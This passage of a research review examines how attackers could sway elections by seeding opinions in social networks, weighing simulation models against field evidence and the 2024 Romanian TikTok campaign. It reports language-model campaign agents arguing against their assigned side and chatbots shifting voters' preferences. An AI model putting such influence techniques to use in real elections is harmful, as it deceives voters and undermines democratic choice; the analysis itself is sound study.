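With three candidates, each voter has an opinion of each one, and rating a candidate above one half no longer implies voting for that candidate. Suppose five voters rate the candidates as follows.

| Voters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

C has the highest median, 0.6, but comes last with one vote. A and B both have a median of 0 but receive two votes each.

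A median can still decide a contest between two candidates. If each voter's stubbornness and link weights are the same for every candidate, the difference between the voter's opinions of C and A also follows the Friedkin-Johnsen rule. C beats A head to head when the median of these differences is above 0. In the example, C beats both A and B by three votes to two, so it wins under the Copeland rule.

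An attacker who wants to raise a Copeland score therefore has several medians to move at once, and the same stooges or links affect all of them. Moving these medians is not enough under plurality, where a voter counts for C only if they prefer C to both rivals. The separate medians do not show whether the same people prefer C in both contests. The methods of Ristache and Biondi and their colleagues would need a new objective for such an election, such as the plurality score that Saha and colleagues maximise.

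### Attackers who see the network but not the opinions

Links between users are often public, while opinions are hard to estimate. Tu, Neumann and Gionis (2023), in *Adversaries with Limited Information in the Friedkin–Johnsen Model*, asked how much harm an attacker could do with the links alone. Their attacker changes the private opinions of k people to 1, with the aim of creating discord instead of winning a vote. They measure discord in two ways, using people's opinions z in equilibrium:

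disagreement = sum over all links of (link strength) × (z_u − z_v)²

polarisation = sum over all people of (z_u − average z)².

Disagreement measures conflict between people who interact, and polarisation measures how widely opinions spread across the whole network.

Both measures depend only on differences between opinions, so the attacker doesn't need to know the opinions themselves. Suppose everyone starts at the same opinion c, and the attacker moves k people to 1. Every difference in the network is then 1 − c times what it would have been if everyone had started at 0, and the discord is (1 − c)² times as large. The same k people therefore create the most discord whatever the value of c, and the attacker can choose them as if everyone started at 0.

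Real opinions vary, so Tu and colleagues prove that the method still works when people mostly agree at the start and some technical conditions hold, including that no choice of k people would remove much of the existing discord. If k is a fixed share of the population, the attacker then achieves at least a constant fraction of the maximum discord possible with full information. For an attacker who changes a tenth of the users, however, the paper's formulas guarantee only about 0.5% of that maximum.

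The attacks did much better in the experiments than the guarantee required. The table shows how much disagreement increased when the attacker changed 10% of users in the first two networks and 1% in the others. The figures for attackers who know users' opinions and for those who don't each come from the best method of that kind.

| Network | Users | Opinions known | Links only | Random users | Most links |
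|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political blogs | 1,222 | 664% | 656% | 217% | 75% |
| Twitter, Delhi election | 548 | 447% | 465% | 216% | 106% |
| Twitter, US politics (large) | 21,999 | 86% | 84% | 22% | −2.4% |
| Twitter, US politics (small) | 3,999 | 7.4% | 5.3% | −0.1% | −0.9% |

The attacker who did not know people's opinions even did slightly better on the Delhi network, which is possible because the methods that used opinions were not exact. The gap for disagreement is largest in the last row, at a factor of 1.4. Opinions varied more in that network than in any other, and across the larger networks this variation was the best predictor of how much the missing information mattered. The method also did much worse when the average opinion was already above 0.8, because the attacker could then push people only a little further. Tu and colleagues therefore reversed the opinion scale in two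 of their Twitter networks, including the large one in the table.

Choosing the people with the most links was worse than choosing people at random in all four networks. In this version of the model, someone with many links gives their private opinion little weight, so changing that opinion has little effect on what they express.

These results do not carry over directly to an attacker who wants votes. When the goal is total approval, a person's value to the attacker in the model of Wang and colleagues is their overall influence multiplied by the distance of their private opinion from 1. Not knowing the opinions therefore matters little if influence varies much more than opinions do. In the symmetric version, where everyone has the same overall influence, only the opinions matter. For plurality, the attacker has to find voters who are close to switching, and cannot do so from the links alone.

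### Attackers who know only probabilities

Abouei Mehrizi, Cruciani and colleagues (2020), in *Election Control through Social Influence with Unknown Preferences*, give the attacker partial information about an election with several candidates. For each voter, the attacker knows the probability of a vote for each candidate. A message in favour of the target spreads by the linear threshold model. If the contacts who have the message carry a total weight b with a voter whom it reaches, the voter's probability p of choosing the target becomes

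(p + b) / (1 + b),

and the probability of each rival is divided by 1 + b. Suppose a voter is 50% likely to choose A, 30% B and 20% the target, C. If reached contacts have a total weight of 0.6, C rises to 50%, A falls to 31% and B to 19%. Since b is at most 1, a voter who initially had no chance of choosing C can reach at most 50%.

For the same seeds and spread, a message about C always improves C's expected margin more than a message about anyone else, because praise for C draws support from every rival in proportion to what that rival has. By contrast, in the example by Castiglioni and colleagues, C could win only if seeds also attacked a rival, because moving B's voters to other candidates required changing their rankings.

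Abouei Mehrizi and colleagues study two versions of the model. In the strict version, only voters who take up the message change their voting probabilities. In the relaxed version, anyone with at least one contact reached by the message changes theirs, even if the pressure was too weak to make them pass it on.

This small difference changes how hard the problem is. In the strict version, a seed with no reached contacts has b = 0, so the seed's own vote does not change. If all links are so weak that the message almost never spreads, seeds influence only one another, and the target's gain depends on the number of links among them. Choosing the best seeds then means solving the densest-subgraph problem.

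In the relaxed version, each reached person contributes a little to every contact's vote, and the task becomes influence maximisation with some people weighted more heavily than others. This is still NP-hard, but the greedy algorithm guarantees about 32% of the best possible gain in expected votes. For the margin of victory, the guarantee is about 11% in constructive control and 16% in destructive control.

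The strongest hardness result for the strict version does assume Gap-ETH, a stronger form of the exponential-time hypothesis. Gap-ETH concerns formulas from 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard logic problem. It states that exponential time is needed even to distinguish formulas with a solution from those in which every attempt violates at least a fixed share of the conditions. A faster 3-SAT algorithm can also make this distinction, so the refutation of the ordinary hypothesis, which Lance Fortnow covered in *The Exponential Time Refutation* on Computational Complexity, also refutes Gap-ETH. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), the new algorithm takes roughly exp(n/√log n) steps, where n is the size of the formula. The exponent grows more slowly than n, which is enough to refute both hypotheses.

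Abouei Mehrizi and colleagues also gave a slightly weaker bound that assumes the ordinary hypothesis, but that bound has lost its support too. A third bound rules out any constant factor, but it assumes a stronger version of the Unique Games Conjecture, with small-set expansion. In October 2026 Dana Moshkovitz gave a talk on a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, as Aaronson noted in *Podcast about the Topic* (2026). That proof alone does not establish the third bound, because the bound needs the stronger version.

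The link to the densest-subgraph problem still holds, as it does in the similar result by Castiglioni and colleagues. The hardness results for choosing stooges, adding links and solving the relaxed model also stand, because they assume only that P and NP differ. The refutation only removes a reason to think the strict version is hard to approximate.

That reason mattered little in practice even before it was refuted. Abouei Mehrizi and colleagues ran the greedy algorithm on two small networks and concluded that the strict version is hard only in specially constructed cases. On a network of 105 political books, linked if the same customers bought them, five seeds put the "liberal" candidate ahead of the "conservative" one in the strict version, and one seed did so in the relaxed version. On a network of 1,224 political blogs, ten seeds were not enough in the strict version, but five were enough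 in the relaxed one.

The "voters" in these tests are books and blogs, and each one's probabilities come from the political labels of its neighbours. The attacker still knows every probability and link weight exactly. The model therefore allows for undecided voters and voters who hide their choice, but not for an attacker whose estimates are wrong.

### Rivals who campaign as well

Most of these attackers face no active opponent. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (Nasim and Fay, 2026) instead has two campaigns with equal budgets compete for the same audience. It also replaces the equations with language models, so the audience reads messages and responds in words.

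The audience is 30 agents run by a language model, each with a persona and an assigned starting attitude. Every agent follows four others. In each round, an agent reads the statements of those it follows and any campaign message addressed to it, then rewrites a short statement of its own opinion. It also still considers its starting opinion, much like stubbornness in the Friedkin-Johnsen model. One campaign is told to argue for a claim and the other to argue against it. Each can send 250 messages over 25 rounds, which are followed by eight rounds without campaign messages. A separate model later converts the written opinions into numbers from −1 to 1.

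Even without a campaign, the agents' average opinion drifted by between −0.15 and +0.15 across the eight claims, towards rejecting false claims and accepting well-supported ones. On the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, this drift accounted for about two fifths of the change when both campaigns were active. Nasim and Fay therefore compared each campaign with a run that had the same network, personas and starting attitudes but no messages.

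The campaigners did not always follow their instructions either. The side told to blame the MMR vaccine for autism argued the opposite in 97% of its messages. The side told to dispute that vaccination programmes have reduced child deaths supported that claim in 58% of its messages. This cannot happen in a numerical model, where the direction of a message is an input. An attacker who uses language models as seeds could not assume that they would argue for their assigned side, although another model or different instructions might produce a different result.

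Nasim and Fay studied timing using the contested claim that economic growth can be fully separated from carbon emissions, on which both sides mostly argued as instructed. Each side spent its budget early, late or evenly. The supporting side gained 0.15 when it spent early and its opponent late, but only 0.06 when both spent early and 0.03 when both spent late. It did best by avoiding its opponent's schedule, while the opponent did best by matching a schedule concentrated early or late. For any pair of schedules, at least one side could therefore gain by switching, so the game has no *pure-strategy equilibrium*.

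Nasim and Fay then sent messages to the same recipients in the same rounds, but replaced the language-model agents with numerical ones that average the opinions of contacts whose views are already fairly close to their own. Each message shifted a recipient's opinion by a fixed amount. Here, both sides should always use their budgets late, because the side that sends the last message has the advantage. The networks, budgets and recipients were identical, so the difference must come from how the language-model agents respond.

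The evidence that there is no equilibrium is moderate. Most pairs of schedules were run only eight times, and the result appeared in 81% of the resampled data sets. On the original claim, the average advantage of avoiding the opponent's schedule was 0.042, and its confidence interval just included zero. But the pattern recurred on a second claim and in a network with two opposing communities, where Nasim and Fay tested only the early and late schedules.

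Tu and colleagues assume that the attacker can move chosen people all the way to an extreme. The experiment also casts some doubt on this assumption, because its campaigns had to persuade language-model agents whose opinions tended to converge. The variance of those opinions fell by 29–45% without any campaign, and every kind of campaign reduced it further on all eight claims. In the two-community network, the campaigns mainly narrowed the gap between the communities. However, language-model agents converge more than people do in comparable discussions, so human audiences may respond differently.

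Both campaigns sent messages to randomly chosen recipients and fixed their schedules in advance. The study therefore tests when to spend a budget, but not whom to choose as seeds or how to respond once a rival's plan becomes visible. Each topic is also a claim that agents accept or reject, so the study doesn't show how a third candidate would change the contest.

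## Whether seeding moves real voters

The simulated attacks can work on real people only if well-chosen seeds spread a message further than arbitrary ones, the people they reach influence others, and that influence changes votes. Researchers have tested these steps separately, and mostly outside elections.

### Do chosen seeds beat random ones?

In *Using Gossips to Spread Information* (2014), Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues compared three kinds of seed in 213 Indian villages. They told three to five households in each village about a free phone number and promised every caller either a mobile phone or some cash. They picked the households at random in 71 villages, picked respected elders in another 71, and in the last 71 picked people whom other villagers had named as good at spreading news. Villages with random seeds averaged 8.1 calls, those with elders 6.9 and those with nominees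 11.7.

Villagers can apparently recognise good seeds without a map of the network. Banerjee and colleagues measure a person's position by *diffusion centrality*, the expected number of times that people hear a piece of news that started with her. If each link passes the news on with probability q in each of T rounds, this is

sum over t from 1 to T of qᵗ × (number of routes of t links that start from her).

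Suppose she has two friends, each with three other friends. Two routes of one link and eight of two links start from her, including two that lead back to her. With q = 0.5 and T = 2, her score is 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 8 = 3. Banerjee and colleagues prove that a villager who only counts how often she hears gossip about each person will eventually rank everyone correctly by this measure. In 33 villages whose networks they had already mapped, the nominees consistently ranked in the top quarter.

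The nominees' advantage shrank little when Banerjee and colleagues controlled for diffusion centrality, though the estimate became less precise. Nominees may also have been more talkative or more trusted, traits an attacker could not learn from network links alone. The message was easy to spread because people did not have to trust the sender and nobody was arguing against it. Even so, the best seeds brought in only about 12 calls from communities of roughly a thousand people.

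Airoldi and Christakis (2024), in *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments*, tested another method that needs no map of the network, with 24,702 people in 176 Honduran villages. They picked households at random and then used a friend's household as the seed. On average, people's friends have more friends than they do, because someone with many friends is counted as a friend by many people. Health workers visited the seed households monthly for 22 months to teach them about pregnancy and infant care. The share of households chosen ranged from none to all across villages.

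Two years after the first survey, Airoldi and Christakis compared the villages on 117 measures of knowledge, attitudes and practices. On 34 of them, seeding friends of random households achieved the same effect as seeding random households, with 7.4% fewer seeds on average. When the analysis accounted for households that had missed many visits, seeding friends was better on 93 measures, but the average reduction in seeds fell to 2.9%.

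For 10 of the 44 practices, the teaching affected people at least two links away from a seed household. Knowledge spread more readily than practices, and whatever the seeds found easy to adopt also spread further. Changing a vote is probably more like changing a habit than learning a fact. The trial also used a far larger proportion of seeds than the simulations do. In villages with seeds, at least 5% of households were seeds, whereas the 100 seeds in the simulated ACM election were 0.16% of the researchers.

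Seeds can also influence social norms, which may be closer to politics. In *Changing climates of conflict*, Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow (2016) mapped the social networks of 56 schools with 24,191 students. In randomly selected schools, they encouraged random groups of 20–32 students to take a public stand against conflict. The effect was stronger in schools where the group happened to include more of the students others paid most attention to. Their *Correction* (2018) lowers the estimated fall in disciplinary reports from 30% to 25% and adds that the overall effect is not statistically significant.

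### When a few more random seeds are enough

Finding good seeds may still not be worth the effort. Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2025) argue in *Just a Few Seeds More* that, in the independent cascade model, choosing seeds at random and adding a few extra usually reaches more people than choosing the best seeds. Where it doesn't, they argue, even the best seeds reach few people.

A 2018 draft of the paper illustrates the idea with a star-shaped network, in which one central person is linked to a large number n of others, who aren't linked to each other. Each link passes the message on with probability one half, so seeding the centre reaches n/2 people on average. A random seed is almost certainly someone at the edge, who informs the centre half the time, so the average is only n/4. But with x random seeds, the chance that at least one informs the centre is 1 − (1/2)ˣ. Five random seeds therefore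 reach about 97% as many people as the centre would. Random seeds can do this well because they often include contacts of popular people, even though they rarely include the popular people themselves.

The general theorem compares random seeds with those chosen by an imaginary planner who knows in advance which links will pass the message on. Suppose links form at random, people have d contacts on average, and each link passes the message on with probability c. If cd is greater than 1, so that each person informs more than one other on average, the planner's s seeds do no better in a very large network than s + x random ones, where x must grow with the network but can grow as slowly as one likes. If cd is 1 or less, even the planner reaches only a share of the population that shrinks towards zero as the network grows. Similar results hold for networks in which a few people have very many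 links.

Random seeding also needs few extra seeds in networks of ordinary size. In a simulated network of 1,000 people with cd = 1.5, seven random seeds came within 5% of the reach of the best five a planner could choose. On a part of Facebook with about 4,000 users, where each link had a 5% chance of transmitting, ten random seeds reached more people than the eleven users with the highest diffusion centrality. This is probably because central users tend to reach the same people.

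This gives a charity in rural India a strong reason not to map networks. Akbarpour and colleagues cite an estimate that surveying the networks of 120 villages would cost about $190,000 and take more than eight months. An attacker who can download a retweet network saves much less by skipping the map. The theorem also has limits that matter in elections.

Random seeding fails when people need to hear from several contacts before they act, because random seeds seldom share a contact. *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* (Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues, 2021) found signs of this in an experiment on a new farming technique in 200 villages in Malawi. Central farmers were important to the technique's spread, and the results fit a model in which many farmers must learn from more than one person before they adopt it. Jackson and Storms (2017) simulated such behaviour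 in *Behavioral Communities and the Atomic Structure of Networks*. Random seeds achieved about 50% of the best possible spread and a greedy method about 80%. When people needed very many contacts to act, even the best seeds achieved little.

In the Indian village networks, random seeding needed up to about 15 extra seeds to beat seeding the most central villagers if the message could travel for only one or two rounds, but fewer than nine if it could travel for three or more. An attacker who starts a few days before the vote therefore has more reason to choose seeds carefully. *Seeding with Costly Network Information* (2019) adds that the theorem concerns the average over random networks, and only cascades that reach a substantial share of the population. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a particular electorate.

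The argument also depends on the message arriving intact, as news of a free phone does. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, opinions weaken each time they pass from one person to another. Suppose a star network has 1,000 people around the centre, and everyone has stubbornness 0.5 and an original opinion of 0. The centre listens equally to all the others, who listen only to her. Seeding the centre raises everyone else to 0.5. Seeding five people at the edge raises the centre to only about 0.003 and the other people at the edge to less than 0.002, because the centre gives each person's opinion a weight of only a thousandth. In the cascade model, the same five people did almost as well as the centre. Whether an attacker needs to choose seeds carefully therefore depends on which model is closer to how political opinions spread.

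A detailed map of the network can also mislead an attacker who uses it to forecast the result. *Non-robustness of diffusion estimates on networks with measurement error* (2024) describes a message spreading outwards from its seed. A single unrecorded link out of the area the message has reached can carry it to a part of the network where nobody has heard it yet, and it spreads quickly from there. Small errors about where the message starts can also lead to wrong forecasts of where it goes.

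### Does influence pass between people?

The largest experiment on this question took place on Facebook on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, showed about 60 million adult users a message that encouraged them to vote, with an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked it. Another 611,000 users saw the message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message. Bond and colleagues then matched 6.3 million users to public records of who had voted.

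Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among users who saw the message with their friends' faces than among those who saw no message, with a standard error of 0.17 points. The message without faces had no measurable effect. For each close friend who received the message with faces, a user was 0.22 percentage points more likely to vote. Bond and colleagues defined close friendships as the fifth of friendships with the most interaction on the site, about ten per user. Other Facebook friends had no detectable effect on turnout, though they made users slightly more likely to click the button.

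Bond and colleagues estimate that the message brought about 60,000 people to the polls directly and another 280,000 through their close friends, a total of 0.14% of the voting-age population. The indirect figure is less certain, because when they shuffled the messages at random among users in a simulation, chance alone often produced effects of up to 0.17 percentage points per close friend, not far below the 0.22 they observed.

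Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election, with 15 million users matched to voting records. The message raised turnout by 0.24 percentage points among those assigned to receive it, and by 0.10 points for each of their close friends. It added an estimated 90,000 voters directly and 180,000 indirectly.

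The second experiment also measured separately the effects of the banner at the top of the page and of news feed stories about friends who had voted. The stories are more like a post by a seed. Their estimated direct effect was 0.10 points, too small to distinguish from zero, and it did not spread to close friends. The banner's effect did spread, but only Facebook could place the banner. The banner also had a button and a link to polling places, which the stories lacked, so its position alone may not explain the difference.

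Both experiments show that people influence those they know well, but neither tests seeding, because nearly every adult user in the country received the message, whereas an attacker starts with a few people. Every 100 recipients generated about 1.8 extra votes among their close friends in 2010 and about 0.5 in 2012. In the simulated ACM election, 100 seeds won over 32,443 people. A seed who campaigns for weeks would presumably have more effect than a single banner, but the gap is very large. The experiments also measured only whether people voted, and higher turnout leaves the margin unchanged if every candidate gains the same number of votes.

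The opinion models make a more specific claim, that people average their contacts' views with their own original view. Friedkin and Bullo (2017) tested this in *How truth wins in opinion dynamics along issue sequences* by having small groups discuss problems with a correct answer. They found that the Friedkin-Johnsen model helps to explain when a group settles on the truth. However, the participants reported how much weight they had given to one another, which an attacker would not know before an election. Small-group discussions of problems with a correct answer also differ greatly from months of political argument among millions of people.

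Tests of such models on the scale of an electorate usually involve real networks but not real changes of opinion. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence, Evolution and Manipulation of Swing Voters in Presidential Election*, give each voter a separate opinion of two parties and let the parties stir up hostility between their supporters. In their simulations, hostile campaigning wins over swing voters up to a point, but when both parties go to extremes, the more hostile one loses. Liu and colleagues describe these findings as validated on retweet networks from the 2020 US election. This shows that the pattern does not depend on an artificial network, but not that voters behave this way, since retweets don't record how far someone's opinion moved or how they voted. The model also gives all voters the same stubbornness and assumes how much weight each group's influence has.

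### Does contact change votes?

Campaigns have good reason to doubt that seeding sways real voters. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines 40 field experiments in which real campaigns contacted randomly chosen voters by post, by phone or in person. It adds nine experiments that Kalla and Broockman ran in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, an organisation that canvasses door to door. In both sets, the average effect on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero. Kalla and Broockman think the same is probably true of online and television advertising, for which they had less evidence.

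Rival campaigns cancelling each other out cannot explain this result, because an opponent doesn't know which voters are in the experiment's control group and any response reaches both groups. Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that party labels settle most people's choice, and that by election day voters have already heard whatever they care to remember. Contact many months earlier often persuaded people when researchers measured the effect immediately, but the effect wore off before the vote. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, a seed's influence doesn't wear off this way because the seed exerts it in every round, whereas someone who receives one leaflet in March is contacted only once.

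The exceptions matter for elections with several candidates. Campaign contact did change votes in primaries, where the candidates belong to the same party, and in ballot measures, where no party label appears next to the options. A crowded primary is therefore a more promising target than a two-party general election. Campaigns also had some success when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the opponent invested heavily in finding voters who might switch because of those positions.

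Working America found such voters by running experiments early in the campaign and then concentrating on the kinds of people who had responded. *What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) reports that this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state than targeting based on polls and intuition. The method worked only in some elections. Neither a map of the network nor the opinions that Saha and colleagues inferred from tweets show which kinds of people respond.

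Canvassers are strangers, however, and the Facebook experiments found that close friends matter most. An average effect of zero for strangers casts doubt on attacks that rely on unfamiliar accounts, but a friend might still change someone's vote.

The best evidence on such accounts comes from the Russian campaign on Twitter before the 2016 US election. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US election* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) linked repeated surveys of about 1,500 Americans to the posts in their Twitter feeds. It found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or votes. Exposure was concentrated among strong Republicans, with 1% of users accounting for 70% of it, and users saw far more posts from domestic news media and politicians. The study did not assign exposure at random, and its sample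 was too small to detect a very small effect. Still, most of the posts went to people who already leaned the intended way, which suggests why there was little effect to find.

Changing what people see from accounts they already know has also had little effect. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment during the 2020 US election that cut the content consenting users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. This had no measurable effect on how they rated the candidates. The intervention resembles Biondi and colleagues' attack, which changes whom people follow, but it was weaker and did not promote a candidate or target voters close to switching.

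Conversations with AI chatbots have produced larger effects. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had people talk to a language model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. In the United States in 2024, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the model's candidate shifted by about 10 points. Lin and colleagues note that these effects are larger than those of typical video advertisements.

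A shift of 3.9 points corresponds to 0.039 on the models' scale from 0 to 1, so it changes a vote only if the voter was already that close to switching. The participants had also agreed to take part in a study and gave the chatbot their attention, unlike someone scrolling past a post. The effects partly fade. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that 36–42% of the change in people's views on political issues remained after a month. Neither study tested whether people persuaded by the chatbots went on to persuade their friends.

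### From a simulated landslide to a close race

These results allow a rough correction of the simulated ACM election, in which 100 seeds raised Konstan's support from 13,990 to 46,433. If each seed talks to 200 colleagues, over four times the average number of co-authors, and no two seeds talk to the same person, the campaign reaches 20,000 researchers directly. Suppose also that each person who switches persuades two friends to switch, matching the ratio of indirect to direct votes in the 2012 Facebook experiment. This assumption is generous, because the experiment measured turnout and nobody has measured the ratio for the choice of candidate.

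| Share of contacts who switch | Direct votes | Including friends | Share of the simulated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6% | 1,120 | 3,360 | 10% |
| 1% | 200 | 600 | 2% |
| 0.39% | 78 | 234 | 0.7% |

The top row uses the gain Working America got from its best targeting, and the bottom row uses the effect of the 2010 Facebook message on turnout. Konstan needed 17,966 more supporters to win the simulated election, over five times as many as the most favourable row provides. With the average effect that Kalla and Broockman found for general elections, he would gain no supporters.

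A close race needs far less. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. Al Gore would have won the state if 269 Bush voters had switched to him. At 5.6 votes per 100 conversations, that would have taken about 4,800 conversations, even if none of those voters persuaded their friends. Gore could also have won by gaining 538 of the roughly 97,000 Floridians who voted for Ralph Nader, or about one in 180. He would have needed more of them because each would have improved his margin by one vote instead of two.

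Raising turnout is a much less efficient way to close the same gap. The 2010 Facebook message raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points. At that rate, bringing out 538 more Gore voters would take about 138,000 recipients, all of them Gore supporters. If the recipients split 55 to 45 in his favour, every 100 extra voters would improve his margin by only ten, and the message would have to reach about 1.4 million people.

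These sums also depend on the attacker knowing where to act. Before the election, nobody could have known that Florida would decide the presidency by so few votes, so an attacker would have had to run a campaign in every state that looked close, each large enough to overcome a gap of thousands. Small organisations are easier targets in this respect. In the 2022 election of the IEEE Computer Society, 414 switched votes would have reversed the result. But turnout was 14.1%, so an attacker who could not tell who would vote would have had to persuade about 2,900 members to switch that many votes.

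Field experiments are too imprecise to show whether a campaign decided a race as close as Florida's in 2000, where the margin was less than 0.01% of the votes cast. The 2010 Facebook experiment matched 6.3 million people to voting records, and its standard error was still about twenty times that margin.

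## Paid influencers and automated accounts in real elections

The published algorithms choose seeds by using a map of a social network to calculate how a message or opinion would spread. The operations investigators have exposed were cruder. Most paid people who already had an audience or created accounts in bulk. Romania's 2024 presidential election is the best one to compare with the models, because it had more than a dozen candidates and because intelligence services, prosecutors and the European Commission have all investigated it.

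### Romania's annulled election

On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right independent, came first in the first round of Romania's presidential election with almost 23% of the vote. The top two candidates in that round go on to a run-off. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate* (2024) traces jumps in activity around Georgescu on Telegram and TikTok before the vote.

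Ten days later the president declassified reports by the country's intelligence services. The reports put the cost of Georgescu's TikTok campaign at one million euros, according to Agerpres' *Declassified documents from CSAT/Romania* (2024). *How TikTok Almost Won the Presidency for Romania's Far-Right Candidate* (Šlerka and Stănoiu, 2024) says they counted more than 25,000 accounts in the campaign. One account had paid influencers $381,000. The services strongly suggested that Russia was behind the campaign but did not say so directly, as the Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia's Digital Trace in Romania's Political Crisis* notes.

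On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the election. It objected to undeclared funding and to a campaign that had hidden its nature from voters and given one candidate an unfair advantage. It did not estimate how many votes had changed. Nicușor Dan, who won the 2025 rerun, said in November 2026 that Russian influence had not been the legal ground for the annulment (Nitu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*).

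*The Great Data Standoff* (2025) describes early evidence of three methods. A network of accounts produced fake engagement, which led TikTok to recommend searches about Georgescu. In at least one undisclosed campaign, influencers with small followings promoted an ideal candidate without naming anyone. Backers also sent virtual gifts, bought with real money, during political livestreams.

The paid influencers most resemble the seed users in the models, who reach people through their contacts. Fake engagement instead changes what TikTok shows to strangers. A campaign that relied on TikTok's recommendations would have had limited use for a map of who follows whom.

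According to the Institute for the Study of War, a TikTok official told the European Parliament that the company had deleted 66,000 fake accounts and 10 million fake followers before the first round. These totals cover the whole platform and do not show how many of the accounts supported Georgescu.

### Who paid

The most detailed allegations concern Bogdan Peșchir, a businessman known on TikTok as "bogpr". In October 2026 prosecutors charged him with electoral corruption, as Pușcaș (2026) reported in *Bogdan Peschir, financier of Calin Georgescu's TikTok campaign, indicted for bribing voters*. They accuse him of spending $290,225 to persuade people to vote for Georgescu:

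| Form of payment | Number | Recipients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok gifts | 868 | 105 | $251,065 |
| Cryptocurrency transfers | 6 | 2 | $39,160 |

The gifts averaged about $2,400 per recipient. According to the prosecutors, Peșchir recruited influencers with a large reach among people interested in the election, and disguised their pay as rewards for creative work in long livestreams. He also gave money to viewers who declared their support for Georgescu, and TikTok users came to believe that voting for Georgescu would earn them a gift. Peșchir says he never made his gifts depend on anyone's political choice, as Buciu (2026) reported in *Mecanismul de influențare a alegătorilor pus la cale de „Regele TikTok-ului”*. He has not yet stood trial.

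The sum is little more than a quarter of what the intelligence services had attributed to him. Romania Insider's *Romanian authorities reveal massive financing for pro-Russian presidential candidate Calin Georgescu* gives their figure as over a million euros, and cites unnamed experts who thought the whole campaign cost more than 50 million. The charges also cover gifts made up to 27 November, three days after the first round, and those made after the vote cannot have affected its result.

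Much of the alleged conduct is closer to buying votes than to seeding. Under plurality voting, a gift to someone who already supports the target candidate wins no votes unless the recipient, or the sight of the gift, sways someone else. The gifts may also have had another purpose. Mediafax's *„Le-am dat șah-mat la TikTok. Punem președinte nou* (2026) describes transcripts from the case in which Peșchir offers the campaign money and ways to lift its livestreams to the top of TikTok's rankings.

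Some of the influencers' money appears to have come from a rival party, the National Liberal Party. It paid for a campaign to promote its own candidate, Nicolae Ciucă, but the campaign ended up promoting Georgescu. *Stenograme* (Buciu, 2026) describes the campaign as diverted and adapted. The communications firm Kensington Communication filed a complaint in 2024, and prosecutors were still working on the case two years later, according to *Doi ani de la alegerile anulate* (Neag, 2026).

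Such a diversion is possible when influencers promote a candidate they do not name. Brussels Signal's *Zero evidence* (2025), an opinion article hostile to the annulment, points out that the hundred paid influencer accounts in the declassified reports used three hashtags, none of which mentioned Georgescu. The article takes this as a sign that the case against him was unfounded. The absence of his name is also consistent with a campaign that other people redirected, for instance by naming him in the comments. In the election models, by contrast, every message is about a particular candidate, so a seed cannot work for someone other than the person who paid.

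### Did it change the result?

Nobody has measured how many votes the campaign won for Georgescu. The official count does show how many it would have needed.

| Candidate | Votes in the first round |
|---|---|
| Călin Georgescu | 2,120,401 |
| Elena Lasconi | 1,772,500 |
| Marcel Ciolacu | 1,769,760 |

Without the campaign, Georgescu would have missed the run-off only if both Lasconi and Ciolacu had finished ahead of him. To have made that difference, the campaign must have won him more than 350,000 votes, about one in six of his total, if those voters would otherwise have stayed at home. If they would otherwise have split evenly between Lasconi and Ciolacu, about 234,000 would have been enough. Even at the best rate that Working America achieved by targeting its canvassing, winning 234,000 votes would take over four million conversations, in a country where about 9.5 million people voted.

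However, campaigns do sometimes persuade people in contests like this one, where the field was crowded and Georgescu had no party label to put voters off. TikTok users may also have seen him many times over several weeks, which no canvassing experiment reproduces.

The timing of the jumps in online activity does not show whether they increased Georgescu's support, since a candidate who is gaining support for other reasons will also attract more viewers. The rerun suggests that much of the support for a candidate like him was real. The authorities barred Georgescu from standing, and George Simion, a nationalist he backed, won 41% in the first round. Together the two men had won about 37% in 2024. But anger at the annulment may have helped Simion, so his result is not conclusive either.

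A far smaller operation could have changed who faced Georgescu. If 1,371 voters had switched from Lasconi to Ciolacu, Ciolacu would have taken second place.

On 17 December 2024, the European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok over whether the company had properly assessed and reduced the risks to the election. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen spoke of "serious indications" of foreign interference, as quoted in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks*. The investigation was still open in October 2026, according to Costache (2026), in *Comisia Europeană continuă ancheta împotriva TikTok după alegerile prezidențiale din noiembrie 2024*. It concerns TikTok's conduct, so even a finding against the company would not show that the campaign decided the vote.

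### Covertly funded influencers elsewhere

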